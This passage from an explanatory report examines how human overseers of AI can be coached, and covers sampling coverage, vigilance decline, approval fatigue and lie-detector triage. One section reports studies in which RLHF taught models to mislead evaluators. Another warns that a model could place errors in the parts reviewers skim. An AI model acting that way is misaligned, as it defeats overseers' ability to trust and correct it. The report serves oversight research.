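A coaching course would therefore need several hundred right answers, as well as wrong ones, to distinguish an overseer who overrules 0.6% of right answers from one who overrules 2%.

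## What can people be coached on when nobody knows the right answer?

A coach can collect several hundred answers marked right or wrong only where someone can mark them, and in those fields there may be little need for coaching. As Irving and Askell point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, anyone who had a reliable source of correct answers would train the model on it directly. Without one, no one can measure whether a judge got the question right, so coaching seems impossible.

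People have little left to judge when a machine can do the checking, as a recent case in mathematics shows. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The proofs establish that computing the permanent, unlike the determinant, takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that this certifies them well beyond what a journal would normally demand. A day after the release, Aaronson, a complexity theorist, understood only a little of how the proofs worked, but he didn't need to judge the arguments to accept the results.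 People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one they care about, but this takes much less time than checking the proof.

The dilemma does not always hold. Known answers can be too few to train a model but enough to teach a person, as when Czech readers improved over 17 pairs of texts. Go professionals learned a great deal from game programs' scores, even though the programs already played far better than they did. A coached overseer can also make different mistakes from a model trained on the same answers, so the overseer is useful as a second check. But for questions that nobody can answer, coaches have to find practice material similar enough for the skill to carry over.

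### When practice produces real skill

Long experience makes some professionals reliable and others merely confident. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled workers such as firefighters, tried to explain the difference in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009). They concluded that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

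- The environment is regular, meaning that there are stable relationships between cues people could identify and what happens next.
- People have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and unambiguous feedback.

A burning building probably gives some sign that it is about to collapse, so a fire commander can learn to sense the danger. Public information gives almost no sign of how a particular share will perform, because the price would already reflect any such sign. People can still learn a skill that involves chance, such as poker, as long as better decisions tend to lead to better results.

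People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm it but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

Oversight meets the first condition only in part. A model doing one kind of task may well repeat its mistakes, and an overseer can learn to recognize the signs of them. But the flaws in two research plans may have nothing in common, and obfuscated arguments contain no cue a judge could use. The environment also changes whenever a developer replaces the model. For example, Epoch AI was testing Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November.

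Feedback on work such as research plans is often late, ambiguous and lopsided. An overseer who approves a bad plan may eventually see it fail, but one who rejects a good plan will probably never find out, because nobody carries it out. Ordinary experience could therefore make overseers more suspicious over time without showing them how much good work they were rejecting.

Overseers can't rely on feeling sure. Kahneman and Klein warn that intuitions can be compelling even in people with no skill at the task. They add that algorithms tend to beat people when the cues are too weak for people to use consistently, and when the cues are so reliable that people fail only through lapses of attention. This suggests that coaching is most worthwhile between these extremes, for tasks with cues that people can learn but nobody has yet turned into an automatic check.

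### Planting known errors

Airports create test cases with known answers during real baggage screening. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the system, Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. It inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was fictitious, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

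A coach could do the same with a model's outputs by planting an error in a correct answer, mixing that answer with ordinary work, and revealing the error once the overseer has decided. The results would also give a rough estimate of how many real errors the overseer misses. Suppose an overseer catches 70% of the planted errors and finds 14 real ones. If the two kinds are equally hard to spot, there were about 20 real errors and the overseer missed six. If the planted errors were easier to spot and the overseer catches only 35% of real ones, there were about 40 and the overseer missed 26.

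The estimate therefore depends on how realistic the fakes are. Earlier research had found that screeners recognised some of the inserted images as artificial. In interviews for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners also described weapons placed where no terrorist would put them, because the weapons would be too easy to find. The researchers then had screeners rate 600 images for both faults. Overseers could similarly learn to notice signs of editing, and so improve at finding planted errors without improving at finding real ones.

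Planted errors also don't measure false alarms. When an overseer flags an output with no planted error, nobody knows whether it contains an error of the model's own. To measure false alarms, a coach has to include outputs that someone has already verified as correct.

The hardest limitation is that people can plant only the errors they can think of. These can still be hard to find, as the ones planted in OpenAI's summaries were. A model could probably plant subtler errors. As long as the original answer was right and the change made it wrong, the coach would know about the error even if no person could have found it. But the subtle errors a model plants may not resemble the ones it makes by accident.

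### Waiting for the truth

Some questions have no known answer today but will have one next year. Forecasting tournaments use such questions and provide the best evidence that a short course can improve people's judgment on them. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed four tournaments held between 2011 and 2015. Each lasted roughly eight to ten months and had 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

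The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to a course of less than an hour. It covered principles such as starting from how often similar events have happened, revising a forecast in proportion to new evidence and averaging independent estimates. They scored everyone with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

Brier score = (forecast for yes − result for yes)² + (forecast for no − result for no)²

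where the result is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the other. A perfect forecast scores 0, permanent 50% forecasts score 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 2.

Trained forecasters' scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's across the four years. The effect is modest. A forecaster who always gives 80% to one outcome and is right 80% of the time averages a score of 0.32. Improving that score by 11% is like saying 83% and being right 83% of the time. But this is a good result for an hour of training, especially since the untrained forecasters could also see their own scores and rankings.

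Practice also helped. Chang and colleagues summarise earlier research as suggesting that just telling people about their biases is the cheapest and least effective kind of training, and that feedback is necessary but probably not enough. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that in the first two tournaments, training, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together all improved both calibration and resolution (how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't).

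The forecasters were unusual. About two-thirds had some graduate education, and the analysis included only those who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. The questions came from intelligence agencies and had deadlines and clear outcomes, which few of a model's outputs have.

The main problem for overseers is delay. If a question takes a year to resolve, they will have stopped using the model by the time they learn the answer. A coach could shorten the wait by asking for smaller predictions, such as whether the team will have to reverse a code change within a month or whether an experiment will give the same result when repeated. Overseers would then get many clear answers while the model was still in use, but they would learn little about slower failures, such as a security hole that nobody exploits for three years.

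### Practising where the answers are known

The remaining approach is to practise in fields with known answers and hope the skill transfers. Irving and Askell recommend starting this way. They accept that expertise in one field often fails to transfer to another, but suggest that the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer even when knowledge doesn't.

The forecasting course offers some support, because it taught general principles and improved accuracy on a wide range of political and economic questions. But all of those questions asked for forecasts, and the forecasters could look up whatever they needed. Khan and colleagues' judges did well on hard questions after practising on easy ones, but no group without practice judged the same debates, so the practice may not have helped.

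Research on professionals is less encouraging. Kahneman and Klein argue that expertise usually covers only some of the tasks in a job. Auditors can be expert with hard figures, such as unpaid invoices, and much weaker at recognising signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. People find it hard to see where their skill ends, so they can remain confident on tasks where they are less accurate. An overseer who has become very good at reviewing code might be too confident in judging a model's legal advice.

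General habits seem more likely to transfer than specific cues. Stating honest probabilities or looking for the claim most likely to be false should help in almost any subject, while knowing which library functions a model tends to invent helps only with code.

Researchers could test this by leaving a whole field out of the coaching. They might coach people on medical questions, showing them the answers, and then test them on contract law without feedback. A comparison group would practise on the medical questions without seeing the answers, then take the same test. Recchia and colleagues' questions would be a convenient start because they cover both subjects. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, because two fields with answer keys may resemble each other more than either resembles a field without one.

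Good practice material is also likely to become scarce. Developers can train models on questions with known answers, so errors on those questions should become rarer. If a model is right 99% of the time, a coach has to check about 10,000 answers to collect 100 natural mistakes. The remaining errors may differ from those the model makes on questions where nobody could correct it.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

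A specialist who can't answer a question may still recognise a wrong answer. A cardiologist might be certain that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial judgments.

Their method applies to questions with a fixed number of options, K, each belonging to a different specialist. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is the right one. A "yes" gives the full answer, and a "no" rules out one option. If q is the share of the "no" questions on which the model avoided the ruled-out option, then

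estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Suppose there are four options, specialists rule out one, and the model avoids that option 95% of the time. A wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the ruled-out option, so the 5% of answers that the specialists caught are about a third of all the wrong ones. That means about 15% of the model's answers are wrong, which matches the 85% accuracy given by the formula.

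Each "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the method needs more of them. To be as precise as n full answers, it needs

n × (1 + (K − 2) / accuracy)

judgments. That is about 3.4 for each full answer in the example, but 71 with 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time. The experiments show the same pattern. On a medical licensing exam, 300 ruled-out options gave an average estimate of 92.7%, matching the figure from the complete answer key. On a test with 16 industries and few questions, the estimate was 10.8%, with a typical error of about 16 points.

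Yin and colleagues also used these estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, so the weak signal was good enough to learn from. But the researchers generated the specialists' judgments from known answers instead of asking real experts, so the experiments don't show how often experts would wrongly rule something out. Many open-ended tasks also have no list of options to divide among specialists, though Yin and colleagues suggest some could be given one. When a large service fails, for instance, each team of engineers can say whether the fault lies in its own component.

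For coaching, it would make more sense to ask the specialist responsible for the model's chosen answer than one picked at random. A firm "no" would then give the overseer who approved that answer reliable feedback, even if the right answer remained unknown. A reliable "yes" would settle the case. But if the specialist could rule the answer out and not confirm it, the overseer would learn very little from a lack of objection, and a course built on such cases would teach people to reject answers without teaching them when to accept one.

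### Skill that goes out of date

A new model can make some of what overseers have learned obsolete, as o1-Pro did for one of Russell and colleagues' experienced readers. An overseer who has learned one model's typical errors therefore needs a new test with examples from the next model when it arrives.

A second kind of decay occurs when developers train a model on the overseers' own ratings. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in every 1,000 answers, and overseers catch 90% of one half and 20% of the other, or 55% overall. If training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often overseers catch it, five errors of the first kind and 40 of the second will remain. The overseers are as skilled as before, but they now catch only 28% of the errors because most of those left are the kind they usually miss. The model has still improved, and fewer errors get past the overseers (about 33 instead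 of 45).

Training might also make a model better at hiding its mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people would rate highly. People are too slow to rate every output during training, so a proxy grader, usually a model trained to imitate them, rates the outputs instead.

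The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, they tried two proxy graders, one of which imitated verdicts from Khan and colleagues' experiment. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

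| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Grader imitating verdicts on such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Grader imitating general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had hardly become more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes in judging them. Those programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

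Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The model had to guess on those questions, and the graders, who never saw the stories, could reward only what sounded right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in one of the three settings with a newer model and gave both the model and the grader the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the grader's scores no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they cut the text again, the newer model learned little, but the scores and accuracy still did not move in opposite directions, so the missing text can't fully explain the earlier pattern. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also left the programming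 result largely unchallenged, although the experiment's code had cut off about a third of those prompts too.

Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that many companies shorten their training texts and that people with limited time can't check long sources either. Shortening the model's own text is hard to defend, because a developer who noticed would normally fix it. Withholding the story from the grader is more reasonable, because it resembles training on work that nobody can check. The original percentages are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training, where graders can usually see the relevant material, but the danger they illustrate is most plausible where there is no ground truth. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human approval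 creates an incentive to mislead, and note that training on users' feedback has already had this effect in released products.

Developers could limit this kind of decay by keeping some coached overseers' ratings out of the model's training. The model would then have less chance to adapt to those overseers' particular blind spots. It could still exploit weaknesses they share with the overseers whose ratings are used, so the two groups would need to have practised different things and to check answers in different ways.

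## What happens to a trained judge when time is short and errors are rare?

Wen and colleagues' evaluators had only minutes to judge each output. Overseers at work may have even less time, and most outputs they see will be correct. Both conditions make people miss errors they know how to recognise, so a coached overseer can do much worse at work than during coaching.

Time matters because a judge gathers evidence piece by piece. Suppose each clue in an output points to the right verdict 60% of the time, independently of the others, and the judge goes with the majority. The judge will be right 60% of the time after one clue, 73% after nine and 85% after 25. Stopping early therefore saves time but lowers accuracy. Coaching can improve this trade-off between speed and accuracy by teaching people to use better clues. If each clue were right 70% of the time, the judge would reach 78% accuracy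 after three clues, compared with 73% after nine of the weaker ones.

### Forty-five seconds with a story

The stories and questions in Michael and colleagues' debates came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection built to test reading of long texts. Timed readers saw a question with four possible answers, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another five seconds to choose. The texts average roughly 4,000 words, and someone reading 250 words a minute gets through about 170 words in 40 seconds. On half of the 6,737 questions, most of the timed readers chose a wrong answer. When new readers had no time limit, their majority answer was right on 89% of those questions and 97% of the others.

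The gap on the hard questions comes partly from how the researchers chose them. They classed a question as hard if timed readers had failed it, and they paid the question writers a bonus for each one. The result shows that skimming can fail where careful reading succeeds, but not how often an overseer will face such a question.

The untimed readers took only about three minutes per question, or 50 to 60 minutes for a text and its 20 questions, because they had to read each text just once. Overseers could save time in the same way by judging many outputs about the same contract or body of code.

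### Chess against the clock

Chess gives a better idea of how much of a trained person's advantage remains under time pressure, because the same experts play at very different speeds. *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (Gobet, 2003) discusses a study by Chabris and Hearst, who used a program to find blunders in top grandmasters' games. A blunder was generally a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves when they had about three minutes per move, and 6.85, only 36% more, when they had less than 30 seconds.

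Gobet considers this a small loss and thinks pattern recognition keeps it small by bringing good moves to mind with little calculation. He cites Adriaan de Groot's remark that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. But Gobet points out that counting blunders misses small errors, which probably decide more games than blunders do at this level.

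Two other studies suggest that better chess players keep an advantage in fast games, but a smaller one. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) found that results in five-minute games accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings. *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas, 2007) found that rating differences predicted results less well as games got faster, even in world championship matches. The studies disagree mainly on whether time pressure affects the strongest players less than others.

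Ordinary players in severe time trouble do much worse. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, found that in online games the average move lost 0.60 pawns when players had plenty of time and 1.36 pawns when they had less than 5% of their time left. Some of this difference arises because players reach different positions late in a game. To separate this from the effect of time pressure, they trained a model to imitate human moves, including the effect of the clock. On positions from real time trouble, people blundered 11.6% of the time and the model 11.4%. When the researchers changed the model's clock input to show plenty of time, its blunder rate on the same positions fell to 9.0%. If the model imitates people well, time pressure caused about a fifth of the blunders.

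The chess results suggest that time pressure will hurt overseers' coached ability to recognize familiar errors less than their ability to work through an output carefully. Someone who has often seen a model invent a particular library function may spot it at a glance, but finding a false step in a long argument still takes time.

### Outputs that take longer to check

The time an overseer needs also depends on how the model writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 75 contractors judge a model's solutions to school maths problems, with 45 seconds for each. At first, the contractors could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers then trained the model only to get the right answer. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and the contractors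 judged them more slowly and less accurately.

In another version of the training, the researchers also rewarded the model for solutions that a much smaller model could check. The contractors found these solutions about as easy to judge as the original ones. The model solved more problems than it had originally, but fewer than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding this loss of accuracy by letting a model reason without restriction and then write a separate proof for people to check.

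The experiment doesn't show whether practised overseers would have coped better. The contractors never learned whether their judgments were right, and the researchers limited each person to four hours, partly to prevent learning. The experiment does show that a developer can make overseers faster without training them. Debate may also speed them up, since Michael and colleagues' debates were about a third shorter than their consultancies and still led to more accurate judgments.

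There is little timed evidence on how people review AI-written code or long records of an agent's actions. Comments from scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) suggest that many reviewers skip such material. The scientists were grading AI-written reviews of research papers, and some of these reviews criticised the papers' code. One scientist said checking code took too long to do regularly. Another accepted an AI reviewer's criticism without reading all the code, and a third used Claude Code to check such a criticism. These are individual comments rather than measured rates, but they show how a shortage of time can lead reviewers to defer to AI.

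### Attention over a long watch

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch the hand of a clock-like device for an occasional double step. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, the sessions lasted over two hours, and even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive.

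Mackworth found that detection clearly declined after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the decades of research that followed. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a later experiment in which detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes. Across 138 experimental conditions from the 1980s and early 1990s, people's ability to tell targets from other signals fell by an average of 0.71 on a standardised scale, which is usually considered a fairly large effect. Researchers still disagree about how much of the decline reflects a loss of ability. People may also become more reluctant to report a target, or stop looking.

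Mackworth found that a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in attention, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline and took up about a tenth of the working time. Practice from one day to the next has also helped people detect more targets with fewer false alarms. Coaching could therefore raise an overseer's starting level of attention, but breaks would still be necessary.

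These experiments mostly used brief signals that people could miss by looking away. Klein and Feltmate note that the psychologist Donald Broadbent expected no decline when the signal stays in view. An overseer's job is therefore more like a radar operator's when an agent's actions scroll past than when the overseer reads a finished report. Keeping each action on the screen until the overseer has dealt with it might help more than training.

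### When errors are rare

People also miss rare targets that stay in view. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports an artificial baggage-screening experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers are also more likely to miss targets when targets are rare.

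Players of Airport Scanner, a phone game about searching luggage, also miss rare items more often than common ones. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of these searches in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice with the rarest items, so some of this gap may be due to inexperience, which coaching could fix.

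When targets are rare, people inspect fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there and need more evidence before they report a target, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Some extra caution about raising alarms is sensible when errors are rare. But people have little voluntary control over the effect, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, so overseers can't easily correct for the rest of it by trying harder.

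A coaching course can therefore overstate how well an overseer will detect errors at work. Suppose half of the outputs on a course are wrong and an overseer misses 10% of the errors. If the fourfold increase applies, the same overseer will miss 40% at work, where only 1% of outputs are wrong, despite having lost no knowledge. Coaches could test people at the realistic error rate, but each person would have to judge thousands of outputs.

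If a new model makes a tenth as many errors, overseers will probably catch a smaller share of them. Fewer errors will get through in total, but the overseers will contribute less to that reduction than we would expect from their test scores.

### Fake weapons in real baggage

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the fake weapons airports insert into X-ray images test screeners and also make targets less rare. But real threats are so rare that it is hard to measure whether this helps screeners find them.

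The best evidence that planted targets improve detection comes from laboratory experiments. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for particular letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding planted targets raised the detection rate for the other targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. False alarms did not rise significantly. The benefit appears to have come from making targets seem more common, rather than from the feedback alone.

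However, when the researchers planted only one kind of target, people got no better at finding the other kind. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often, but did not inspect more shapes overall. Overseers who see only planted citation errors may likewise get no better at noticing faulty calculations, so a coach would have to plant every kind of error that matters.

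Planting enough errors also takes time. In the first of these experiments, a quarter of the displays contained a target once the researchers had added the planted ones. To reach the same share with a model that is wrong 1% of the time, a coach would have to add 320 faulty outputs to every 1,000 real ones, giving the overseer nearly a third more work. Adding fewer might still help, but probably less.

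Simpler remedies have mostly failed. The same paper reports that it didn't help to force people to wait before answering or to show them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, paying more for rare targets improved detection, though how often a target appeared mattered more than the reward. Another option is to have two people screen each image, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over this approach.

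### When the agent has to wait

An accurate review can still come too late. Latency is the delay between an output and the judgment on it. Suppose an agent acts every 10 seconds and waits two minutes for a person to review each action. Each step then takes 130 seconds instead of 10, so a job of 100 actions takes more than three and a half hours instead of about 17 minutes.

If people review only some of the actions,

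slowdown = 1 + (share reviewed × review time) / time per action

Reviewing only selected actions can save far more time than reviewing each one faster. Halving the review time to one minute would still leave the agent running seven times slower, while reviewing one action in 20, at two minutes each, would make it only 1.6 times slower. The two minutes may also include time before the overseer sees the request. Coaching overseers to judge better wouldn't shorten that wait, but hiring more of them could.

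If the agent doesn't wait, it will have taken 12 more actions by the time the verdict arrives. Whether that matters depends mostly on how easily people can undo them.

| Kind of oversight | Delay it can usually tolerate |
|---|---|
| Rating outputs for later training | Days or weeks |
| Reviewing a code change before release | Hours or days |
| Approving a large payment or permanent deletion | Minutes or hours, if the agent waits |
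| Stopping a fast cyberattack or data leak | Seconds or less |

Large payments and permanent deletions are good candidates for human approval because they are usually rare enough that the agent can wait. Even the most skilled person can't review a fast attack step by step, so an automatic system has to block it or pause the agent until someone can look.

### What practice can shorten

Coaching saves the least time when most of a review is reading, because practice at judging is unlikely to make anyone read much faster. Suppose an overseer spends six minutes reading an agent's record and two minutes deciding whether it is acceptable. If practice halves the time to decide, the review only shortens from eight minutes to seven.

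Judges could save more time by learning where mistakes are likely. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied chess endgames that computers have solved completely, so they knew which moves were mistakes. The difficulty of a position predicted mistakes much better than the player's skill or the time available. Even simple measures of difficulty, such as how many of the possible moves were mistakes, helped predict whether players would make one.

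Overseers have no such database and would have to estimate difficulty themselves. Coaching records could help by showing which kinds of output each overseer tends to misjudge. Someone who often misses faulty statistics but rarely misses a broken link could check the links quickly and spend more time on the statistics.

A model trained on the overseers' ratings could learn to make its errors in the parts they skim, so overseers should also read a few randomly chosen passages carefully, even if they look easy.

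## How much of a model's output can trained people cover?

Even overseers who know which parts of an output to read carefully have limited time, and a widely used model may produce millions of outputs a day. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the more central problem is a model that takes many actions, any one of which a person could understand after enough investigation. Discussions of scalable oversight tend to focus instead on actions too subtle for any human to understand. Since nobody has time to investigate every action, the aim is to get better judgments from the same amount of human time.

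For example, an agent might add a feature to a program and submit the change for approval. A reviewer who studied the program, the agent's tests and the record of its work could probably establish whether the change opens a security hole. The review might take a day, and the agent may submit dozens of changes in that time.

Shlegeris concedes that some actions are too subtle for people to evaluate on any budget. If checking one action would cost more than the whole AI project, the check is effectively impossible. But he expects much of the risk to come from early models that aren't much smarter than people. A project that spent its entire budget checking one dangerous action by such a model would probably see the danger. In practice, it will spend a tiny fraction of its budget on each action and may miss the danger. The argument gets weaker as models become smarter relative to people.

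### Coverage and detection

Throughput is the number of judgments a team can make in a given time, and coverage is the share of a model's outputs that a person reviews. Suppose 100 reviewers each make 72 judgments a day, or one every five minutes for six hours. Five minutes is more than a glance takes but fairly short for a proper check. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checking the facts in single sentences written by Google's Gemini averaged between 13 and 25 sentences an hour.

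If the model produces a million outputs a day, the team covers 7,200 of them, or 0.72%. Spreading its 600 hours evenly over everything would leave about two seconds for each output. If the reviewers pick outputs at random instead,

share of all faults caught = coverage × detection rate

The reviewers detect 60% of the faults in the outputs they check, which is 0.43% of all the faults. Coaching that raised their detection rate to 90% would be a remarkable success, but it would raise the share of all faults caught only to 0.65%. If 1% of the outputs are faulty, the team would catch 65 faults out of 10,000 instead of 43. Hiring 50 more uncoached reviewers would catch as many.

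Coaching can also add only so much: a team that starts out detecting 60% of the faults in the outputs it reviews can catch at most 1.67 times as many, even if it learns to detect all of them. Reviewing every output would let it catch almost 140 times as many.

### What a random sample can find

The share of faults caught understates what reviewers can do about faults that keep recurring. Once they have found one example, the developer can look for the cause, search for similar cases automatically and perhaps fix them all. What matters then is the chance of recognising at least one:

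chance = 1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

where p is how often the fault occurs, d is the detection rate and n is the number of outputs reviewed. The table gives this chance for one day's sample of 7,200.

| How often the fault occurs | Chance at 60% detection | Chance at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 outputs | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 35% | 48% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| 1 in a million | 0.4% | 0.6% |

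Even uncoached reviewers will almost certainly find the most common of these faults within a day. Coaching helps most with faults that occur about once in 10,000 outputs, though a working week of sampling would also raise the uncoached team's chance of finding one to 88%. Sampling is almost useless, however good the reviewers are, for something that happens once in a million outputs, such as an agent deleting a company's only backup, and a single occurrence may be enough to do the damage.

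Coaching also makes a sample with no detected faults stronger evidence that faults are rare. If the team finds no faults in n outputs, it can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3 / (n × d), where d is the share of faults it detects. For 7,200 outputs, that limit is 694 faults per million at 60% detection and 463 at 90%. To calculate it, the team has to know its detection rate at work, which may be well below its rate on a course.

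### Code and commands in 2026

Some companies now produce far more code per potential reviewer than they did two years ago. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 and that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If a colleague took 20 minutes to check one engineer's daily code in 2024, the same check would now take 15 hours at the same pace. A colleague with two hours to spare would cover 13% of the code.

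The burden of human review may be lighter. The prospectus doesn't define a contribution or state how much of the code reaches production without human changes, and Claude does some of the reviewing. But engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code themselves, so more of their job depends on how well they judge it.

Coverage can also be poor even when people are asked to approve every action. Claude Code used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file, which can mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were presumably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. However, the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do push back on some kinds of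 output.

For a controlled coding study, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. A person who read only one request in five, but caught 70% of the dangerous ones among them, would have refused about the same share of dangerous commands as the testers did.

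An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 that it let through, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. The testers were working in someone else's test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic doesn't report how often they or the classifier stopped harmless commands. The study is also weak evidence about coached overseers, because there is no sign that anyone had taught the testers what to look for. Still, knowing what a dangerous command looks like doesn't help someone who has stopped reading them, and asking people less often may help more than training them.

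Anthropic has since made the classifier the default for most users, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who had started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December. On his team, about 10% of recent sessions contained a blocked action. Someone who reviewed only those sessions would read about a tenth as many, but would miss any dangerous action in the other 90% or so.

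### Sending suspicious answers to reviewers

Reviewers achieve much more if a program picks out the outputs most likely to be faulty. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tried this on answers used for training. Their lie detector is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to score each answer for signs of deception. High-scoring answers go to a reliable but expensive reviewer, and the rest to a cheap one who is easier to fool.

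Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested the method on models of very different sizes. With the detector set to flag 99% of deceptive answers, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. The detector seems to work better on larger models because their internal activity separates honest and deceptive answers more cleanly.

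The weakness is false alarms. Their number is

false alarms = answers × (1 − share deceptive) × false-alarm rate

so even a modest rate produces a great many when most answers are honest. When the detector had learned from the same kind of data that it was checking, and flagged 90% of deceptive answers, it also flagged 0.3% of the honest answers from a Llama model. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged between 3.7% and 14% of Llama's honest answers, and between 43% and 67% of those from a Qwen model.

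The next table applies some of these rates to the team of 100. It assumes that 1% of a million answers are deceptive, that the detector flags 90% of those, and that the team reviews 7,200 of the flagged answers at random.

| How the team's answers are chosen | Answers flagged | Deceptive answers caught at 60% detection | At 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with no detector | n/a | 0.43% | 0.65% |
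| Detector with 43% false alarms | 434,700 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Detector with 14% false alarms | 147,600 | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Detector with 0.3% false alarms | 11,970 | 32% | 49% |

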